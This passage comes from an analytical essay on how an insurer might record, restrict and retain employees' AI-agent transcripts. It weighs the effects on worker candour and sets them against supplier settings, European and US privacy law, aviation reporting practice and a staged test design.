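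That index measures what people said they would do. The effects were much weaker when the researchers made real requests. Workers who had seen the explanation were 3% less willing to let an AI developer use their survey answers, which was only marginally significant. They also asked for about $13 more to take part in a longer survey for training AI, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The draft is from September 2025, and its authors mark it as preliminary.

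*Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing* (Conaway, 2026) mentions reports of developers keeping their best prompts from colleagues. Conaway works for DORA, a research programme on software development, but these reports come from a podcast. They concern rivalry over rankings, not fear of replacement. No study cited here measured whether workers write fewer or worse corrections once they know that their employer reuses them.

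The insurer should still take seriously the possibility that handlers withhold expertise, because this would be hard to notice. A handler might change 4,200 to 420 without adding that this repair firm's invoices often have faint decimal points. The payment would be right, but the next handler and the developer would learn nothing from the correction.

### What happens to the record

All of this can make the record misleading even if its entries are complete and nobody has altered them.

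| What handlers do | What the record shows | What a manager might wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Give the agent pointless tasks | More tasks and tokens | The agent has become essential |
| Ask a chatbot on their phones | Fewer questions | Handlers need little help |
| Change correct amounts to look independent | More corrections | The agent makes many mistakes |
| Accept amounts unchecked to look keen | Fewer corrections | The agent is reliable |
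| Correct amounts without explaining why | Correct payments, no reasons | There was nothing to learn |

Padding can also distort measures of quality. Suppose agents get 900 of 1,000 real tasks right, a success rate of 90%. If handlers add 500 trivial tasks and the agents get them all right, the rate rises to 93%, although the agents are no better. If the agents do badly on the extra tasks, the rate falls instead.

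Almog's results show that AI can look less useful than it is when workers' use of it is visible. AI help raised accuracy by 23.8 points when workers' reliance on it was private, but by only 20.3 points when the specialist could see it. A manager who had only the second figure would underestimate what the AI could contribute by about 15%.

Token counts are easy to inflate, so Conaway recommends measuring use by team, application or type of task rather than scoring individuals. The insurer would again learn more by comparing payments with invoices, but that wouldn't show how handlers had used the agent. Reading their prompts might show this, as it did at Meta, but it would also expose questions like the one about gradual damage, so the insurer first has to decide who may read the prompts.

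## Setting who may read the record, for what purpose and for how long

If the insurer buys its AI tools from Microsoft, OpenAI or Anthropic, the supplier's default settings largely determine who may read a handler's prompts. The insurer can change most of these settings, but it first needs to find out what they are.

### What employers can read today

According to Microsoft, its audit log records who used Copilot, when and in which program, and which files Copilot opened. The log identifies each prompt and reply by a number but doesn't include the text, which Microsoft keeps separately. Microsoft keeps the log entries for 180 days by default.

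A worker's chat messages can be stored in a hidden folder in her mailbox. Microsoft explains that compliance staff can search this folder with eDiscovery tools, which companies use to find evidence for legal cases. If the worker deletes a chat covered by a retention policy, it disappears from her screen but stays searchable until the retention period ends. Even when the policy is to delete messages after one day, deletion can take 16 days, and a legal hold suspends it. Messages covered by the policy remain searchable if she leaves the company.

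Managers usually see less than security analysts do. The Copilot Dashboard shows figures only for groups, with a default minimum of ten people that an administrator can lower to five. A separate report on Copilot Chat counts each person's prompts and active days but hides names by default. heise's *Microsoft Purview* reports a change in 2026 that lets security analysts read AI conversations linked to a warning sign, such as a possible data leak. Names stay hidden until an authorised analyst reveals them.

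OpenAI gives employers workers' names more readily. Its *Workspace analytics for ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* describes an export that lists each worker's name, email address, number of messages and rank in the workspace, but no message text. Another view sorts conversations by type of task without identifying anyone, and its chart by department omits groups with fewer than ten members. Employers who need the text can get it through a separate compliance service. Illingworth's *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness* (2026) quotes OpenAI's documentation as saying that the logs for its Work product include users' prompts and the agent's responses.

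Anthropic's equivalent is the Compliance API, which lets a company's own software collect records. *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* lists chats, uploaded files and agent sessions with their tool calls. By default, Anthropic keeps chats until somebody deletes them, and the shortest automatic deletion period an employer can set is 30 days. It keeps the log of events, such as logins, for six years whatever the employer chooses. Anthropic's *Get started with the Claude Enterprise Analytics API* describes counts of each person's conversations and messages. *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise*, Anthropic's announcement about its office agent, also describes a record close to the entry for the handler's click, which is linked to a user's account and shows whether each of the agent's actions was approved manually or automatically.

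### Anthropic's smart reports

Anthropic's *Get started with smart reports* describes a newer tool, in which Claude reads a sample of a team's sessions over a period of up to 28 days and writes a report for managers. The report groups the work by type, shows its cost and lists common problems. A manager can click on a type of work to see individual sessions, each with a date, a cost and a one-paragraph summary.

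The tool is off by default. When an employer turns it on, it replaces each name with "User" unless an owner also allows names, and it logs each time a reader reveals them. The reports omit summaries of sessions that Claude identifies as touching on subjects such as health, union activity or complaints about harassment. Anthropic says employers should not use the reports to evaluate individuals or make employment decisions.

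Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Debuts Tool for Your Boss to Spy on Your Claude Chats*, doubts that the anonymity will hold, and points out that people had already used AI models to identify participants in an earlier anonymised data set from Anthropic. Hiding names protects a worker from casual curiosity but does little to stop a manager who wants to identify her. At the insurer, a summary might read "asked about the meaning of gradual damage, then settled a water-damage claim for 4,200 euros", and a manager could look up who settled that claim in the claims system without using an AI model. Anthropic's guide recommends reports on single teams but gives no minimum team size, so in a team of four a date alone could be enough to identify someone.

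| Supplier | What it shows by person | What it shows only for groups | Where employers find the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Times, programs and files; prompt counts with names hidden by default | Copilot Dashboard, at least ten people by default | Hidden mailbox folder |
| OpenAI | Name, message count and rank | Types of task | Compliance logs |
| Anthropic | Message counts, and approvals of an agent's actions | Types of work and their cost; session summaries hide names by default | Compliance API |

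Illingworth knows of no case in which an employer disciplined someone for what they typed into a company AI tool, but ordinary messages have led to dismissals. After one report of misuse at a contact centre in Dundee, the telecoms company BT read through three months of Teams messages and dismissed two people. Both won claims for unfair dismissal because the managers had made up their minds in advance, and they were awarded £26,396 and £31,553.

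### What European law allows

The leading European case concerns Bogdan Bărbulescu, a Romanian sales engineer whose employer asked him to open a Yahoo Messenger account to answer customers' questions. Company rules banned private use. In July 2007 the employer recorded his messages for about a week. When he denied using the account privately, it produced a 45-page transcript that included intimate exchanges with his fiancée, and then dismissed him.

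In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights decided by eleven votes to six that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his private life and correspondence. It did not forbid employers to monitor messages. It held that "an employer's instructions cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero", and listed what national courts must examine:

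- whether the employer gave notice of the monitoring, and of its nature, before it began
- how much it monitored, for how long, and how many people saw the results
- what reason it had, with a stronger one needed for reading content than for recording that a message was sent
- whether a less intrusive method would have worked
- what happened to the employee as a result
- what safeguards existed, especially against reading content without warning

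For claim 7731, the insurer has a good reason to record the approval. It would struggle to justify reading the question about gradual damage, because it can trace the overpayment without doing so.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets more detailed rules. The handler's questions are very likely her personal data, since the EU's Court of Justice held in *Nowak* (2017) that an exam candidate's written answers were his personal data. Her consent is usually a poor legal basis for keeping them, because an employee can't easily refuse her employer. Most employers rely instead on a legitimate interest, which requires that the processing be necessary for that interest and that the worker's interests not outweigh the employer's. The insurer must tell her why it keeps the data, who receives it, and either how long it will keep it or how it will decide. If it collected transcripts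 to repair its agents, it can't simply start using them to rank handlers.

"Necessary" also limits how long records may be kept. In December 2023, France's data-protection authority fined the company that runs Amazon's French warehouses, partly for keeping detailed scanner data and productivity statistics on every worker for 31 days. Amazon challenged the decision. A chat transcript reveals far more than scanner data, so an insurer that keeps every chat indefinitely because that is the default setting takes a considerable legal risk.

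Under Germany's Works Constitution Act, the works council, an elected body that represents employees, also has a right of co-determination over technical systems that monitor workers' behaviour or performance. Labour courts apply this to any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. If the employer and the council can't agree, a conciliation board decides. An insurer with a works council therefore can't introduce readable transcripts on its own, even if it wants them only for debugging.

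A company let its staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts in a web browser, and its works council asked the Hamburg labour court to stop this. In 2024 the court refused, partly because the employer couldn't see what staff typed and so wasn't monitoring them. The council would have had more power over a company tool with a proper audit trail.

### The United States and Britain

US federal law is much more permissive. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 restricts reading other people's messages, but it has exceptions for consent and for the provider of the communications system, which at work is often the employer. Federal labour law also protects workers who discuss pay and conditions with each other. New York requires private employers to give new staff written notice of electronic monitoring and obtain an acknowledgement. California's consumer privacy law gives employees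 of larger businesses rights to notice and access. None of these laws sets a general test of necessity like the European one.

Britain retained most of the GDPR after leaving the EU. Its government consulted until 30 September 2026 on further rules for workplace monitoring. According to Illingworth, the options were a statutory code of practice, a duty to consult unions before installing a system, and guidance without legal force.

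### Separating faults from appraisal

Wells, Moorman and Werner (2007) asked employees why they thought their employer monitored them. Those who thought it was meant to help them develop considered it fairer and were more satisfied with their jobs than those who saw it as a deterrent. But satisfied employees may simply assume better motives. In the dissertation *Electronic Monitoring of Employees*, whose studies include 361 employees of 29 organisations, Siegel (2022) also concludes that the purpose of monitoring matters to how people perceive it. These studies are decent evidence about attitudes, but they don't show that workers who trust the purpose will ask more questions.

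Airlines have tried to make such a purpose credible. Aircraft record speed, height, engine settings and much else, and airlines analyse the data from ordinary flights for signs of danger, such as approaches that are too fast. EU rules require such a programme for aeroplanes above 27 tonnes, and it must be non-punitive and protect the source of the data. Analysts normally work without crew names. If they need to know why a crew did something, a gatekeeper, often a pilot trusted by the pilots' union, contacts the crew. In the United States, where the programmes are voluntary, the aviation regulator promises not to use the data to penalise pilots or airlines, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

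Better evidence that protection changes behaviour comes from air traffic control. Denmark introduced confidential, non-punitive incident reporting by law in 2001. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by an international group of aviation safety specialists, describes a rise from about 15 reports a year to more than 900 in the first year. The same law made it an offence not to report, so protection from punishment can't explain the whole rise, and more reports don't necessarily mean safer flights. Even so, such a large rise suggests that controllers had been leaving many incidents unreported.

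The insurer would benefit most from copying the gatekeeper role. A developer who wants to know why handlers accept misread amounts could study transcripts with the names removed and ask a trusted senior handler to speak to the people concerned. The handlers' managers would never see the transcripts. The insurer would have to put this arrangement in an agreement that handlers could enforce, because a promise alone may not convince them. Amazon told its staff that token counts would not affect their performance reviews, and some did not believe it.

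But the protection for pilots has a clearer boundary than the handler's would, because flight data shows what the aircraft did, such as flying too fast on an approach, while a handler's question shows what she doesn't know. Her questions are more like cockpit voice recordings, which aviation law protects more strictly than flight data. Airlines may not routinely listen to those recordings to assess crews.

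### Telling workers and showing them their records

Openness about monitoring is a legal duty in Europe, and the meta-analysis by Ravid, White and colleagues links it with better attitudes. Stanton and Barnes-Farrell (1996) had 108 people do an office task under electronic monitoring. Those who could delay or prevent the monitoring felt more in control and performed better. Those who knew exactly when it was happening felt less in control than those who did not. One laboratory experiment can't settle how to design a notice, but it suggests that the insurer should explain its rules clearly once rather than flash a warning on the screen whenever someone opens a transcript.

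A notice about who may read the record won't stop handlers from censoring themselves. The Federal Reserve's committee members knew exactly what would happen to their words, and newcomers still asked fewer questions. A handler who reads that "authorised persons may review conversations for business purposes" will probably imagine the reader she would least want. But a statement that her manager can't open her questions, if true, gives her less reason to hide them.

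She should also be able to read what others can read about her. The GDPR already gives her a right to a copy of her personal data, subject to other people's rights, so the insurer may have to black out the claimant's bank details. Her right to know who looked is less certain. In *Pankki S* (2023), a man who was both an employee and a customer of a Finnish bank asked which colleagues had looked at his customer data. The EU's Court of Justice held that he could learn when and why they had looked, but not normally the names of staff who had acted on the bank's instructions.

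There seems to be no good study of whether access to their own task records makes workers more candid. Access would at least let the handler correct a mistake or add an explanation before someone relied on the entry. A daily score could add stress, since monitoring with feedback was associated with more stress in the studies that Siegel and colleagues combined. The insurer can let her see her records when she wants to without sending her a ranking every morning.

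### A reason for every transcript

The insurer could require anyone who opens a transcript to state why, and limit what they see to that reason.

```
Request to open a transcript
Reader        fraud investigator, signed in with own account
Reason        payment and invoice differ, claim 7731
Period        12 May 2026, 14:02:06 to 14:03:07
Approved by   compliance officer outside the claims department
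Handler told  within 14 days, unless this would harm an inquiry
Access ends   after 7 days
```

The investigator wouldn't see the handler's question about gradual damage, because the handler asked it at 13:43, outside the time limit. The limit would also have stopped one complaint at BT from growing into a search through three months of messages.

Hospitals have tried similar controls because staff sometimes look up patients out of curiosity. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022) studied 444 hospital employees whom software had caught opening records without a proper reason. Only 2% of those who received a warning email did it again, compared with 40% of those who received none. The study was not randomised, and Culbertson ran the company that made the software, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

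The email worked because somebody had checked the log. Røstad and Edsberg (2006) studied a Norwegian hospital system that let staff override access limits if they gave a reason. Staff used the override so routinely that nobody could realistically review all the entries. Anthropic makes the same point about its own records in a training lesson: "a record no one reviews isn't actually a control". The insurer should therefore keep requests rare, have someone outside the claims department read a sample of them each month, and tell the works council how many requests were made.

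These limits have to cover software too. If a program searches every transcript and sends a manager a list of names, every transcript has been accessed, even if the manager reads only the list.

### Deleting text before metadata

The insurer will have little use for the handler's questions after a few weeks, but it may need the records of the approval and the payment for years. In Germany, most contractual claims expire three years after the end of the year in which the claimant learned of them. If the insurer discovers the overpayment in 2026, it has until 31 December 2029 to sue for the money. The AI Act's six-month minimum probably doesn't apply to this agent, so the insurer could use a schedule like the one below, with illustrative periods.

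| Part of the record | Who may read it | How long to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval, text on the approval screen, amount, payment | Auditors, claims managers, the handler | Until claims about the payment expire |
| Invoice and the agents' own model calls | Developers, without the handler's name | One year |
| Step identifiers and times | Developers and auditors | As long as the approval |
| Handler's other questions and drafts | The handler; others only with an approved reason | 60 days, unless a dispute begins |
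| Message counts by person | The handler | 60 days, then team totals only |
| Log of who opened transcripts | The handler (dates and reasons), compliance staff | As long as the approval |

The table has a row for message counts because metadata can be as useful as text for judging people. A manager who can't read any prompts can still see from the counts which handler ranks last.

If each entry has its own encryption key, as in *Agent Flight Recorder*, the insurer can effectively delete text even from an append-only record. Once it destroys the key for the question about gradual damage, nobody can read the question, but the encrypted entry stays in place and the hash chain still matches. The insurer also has to find every copy, because deleting a chat at the supplier doesn't delete text the insurer has already exported. Since December 2025, OpenAI's *New compliance and administrative tools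 for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024) has described its exports as log files that can't be altered.

Early deletion can destroy evidence before investigators collect it, as has happened in aviation. Many cockpit voice recorders keep only the last two hours. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines aircraft in flight, and because nobody stopped the recorder after the landing, it recorded over the conversation that investigators wanted. Europe already required 25 hours on new large aircraft, and the US Congress adopted the same length that year. Sixty days might also be too short for the insurer. It could prevent much of the loss by suspending deletion for a claim after any complaint, error report or unusual payment, but this would not help if the first sign of trouble came after the sixty days had passed.

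### The argument for wider access

Restricting access to records can protect wrongdoers. If a handler is approving inflated claims for a friend, and her manager needs a specific reason to open a transcript, he may never see the evidence inside it. The restrictions can also help the company hide misconduct. A compliance officer who dislikes where an inquiry is heading can refuse a request for records, and a short deletion period can remove the evidence that a manager told staff to skip the invoice, much as it suited Google to leave chats unsaved.

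European case law supports the first of these worries. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), a supermarket with unexplained stock losses filmed its cashiers with hidden cameras for ten days and dismissed those it caught stealing. The European Court of Human Rights found no violation, because the employer had a reasonable suspicion of serious misconduct and had limited the filming. Always notifying workers before anyone reads their messages would therefore go further than the Court requires, and the insurer should allow an exception for such cases.

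Wider access may also catch less than its supporters expect. Suppose 20 of 10,000 transcripts in a month contain signs of fraud, and an investigator reads 300 at random. The probability of finding at least one is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{20}{10{,}000}\right)^{300} \approx 45\%$$

and that assumes that the investigator recognises fraud on sight. Comparing every payment with its invoice, and every claimant's account number with those of past claims, would probably find more, and needs no transcript. The result of such a comparison then supplies the reason for opening one.

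This argument weakens if an AI model reads all 10,000, which is now cheap. The insurer would then catch some fraud that leaves no mark on the payments, but it would have to tell every handler that a model reads everything she types. I expect that would cause most of the harm to candour described earlier, though no study has measured the trade-off. A sensible compromise is to let software scan for a short published list of serious matters and have a person outside the claims department read what it flags. The insurer should also let workers open their own transcripts to report a manager, so that the restrictions don't protect only those who control access.

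### Testing the rules in stages

Since so little of this evidence comes from task records, the insurer should measure the effect on its own staff. It can introduce recording team by team, in random order, and compare the teams already being recorded with those that are not yet.

1. Agree the test with the works council, and tell all handlers what the insurer will measure.
2. Count questions and other events in every team for two months, without keeping the text of handlers' questions.
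3. Each month, choose two more teams at random and start keeping their text, with the access rules in force.
4. Compare each team with its own earlier figures and with the teams that have not started.
5. Stop before the last teams start if the results pass a limit set in advance.

The insurer can't know how many questions people asked before recording began unless it recorded something, so the second step provides a baseline by counting questions in every team. The test then measures the effect of keeping readable text, not of all recording. The insurer could use the same design to compare two access rules, for example by letting managers read the text in half of the teams.

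| Measure | Source | What a change might mean |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the agent | Counts by team | A fall may mean more knowledge, more guessing or another channel |
| Claims passed to a supervisor | Claims system | A rise may mean that handlers now ask people |
| Agent's proposals accepted | Counts by team | A change in either direction may be for show |
| Unapproved AI tools | Anonymous survey, team totals of visits to chatbot sites | A rise suggests that questions have moved |
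| Wrong decisions on policy wording | Independent check of a sample of claims | A rise suggests guessing |

Supervisors shouldn't read every rise in reported problems as bad news. Edmondson (1996) found that hospital units with better-regarded leaders recorded more medication errors, apparently because nurses there were more willing to report them.

Handlers may lie about unapproved tools even in an anonymous survey, but chance can protect them. Each handler privately rolls a die before answering whether she used such a tool last month. On a one she answers "yes" whatever the truth, on a six she answers "no", and otherwise she answers truthfully. Nobody can tell what a particular "yes" means. If 30% of handlers answer "yes", the estimated share who used a tool is

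$$\frac{0.30 - \tfrac{1}{6}}{\tfrac{4}{6}} = 20\%$$

The price is precision, so the method works only with several hundred answers.

Sample size is the main difficulty with the other measures too. Suppose the insurer wants to detect a fall in accepted proposals from 30.5% to 26.2%, as among Almog's freelancers. With an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, each group needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.305 \times 0.695 + 0.262 \times 0.738)}{(0.305 - 0.262)^2} \approx 1{,}700$$

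decisions. That would take a busy department a few days, but the formula assumes that the decisions are independent. They are not, because some handlers habitually accept what the agent proposes and others habitually change it. To allow for this, the insurer multiplies $n$ by

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of decisions from each handler and $\rho$ measures how alike one handler's decisions are, from 0 for not at all to 1 for identical. With 50 decisions each and $\rho = 0.1$, the multiplier is 5.9, so each group needs about 10,000 decisions from some 200 handlers. Collecting more decisions from the same people hardly helps. Even with an unlimited number from each, the group would need about 170 handlers.

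An office with forty handlers, twenty in each group, could reliably detect only a change of about 14 percentage points or more by this method. Comparing handlers with their own earlier behaviour makes smaller changes detectable, because it removes the effect of their lasting habits, but similarities within teams make changes harder to detect. A small insurer that finds no clear difference has therefore not shown that recording is harmless. It could pool results with other insurers that use the same design, or keep the stricter access rules until it has more evidence.
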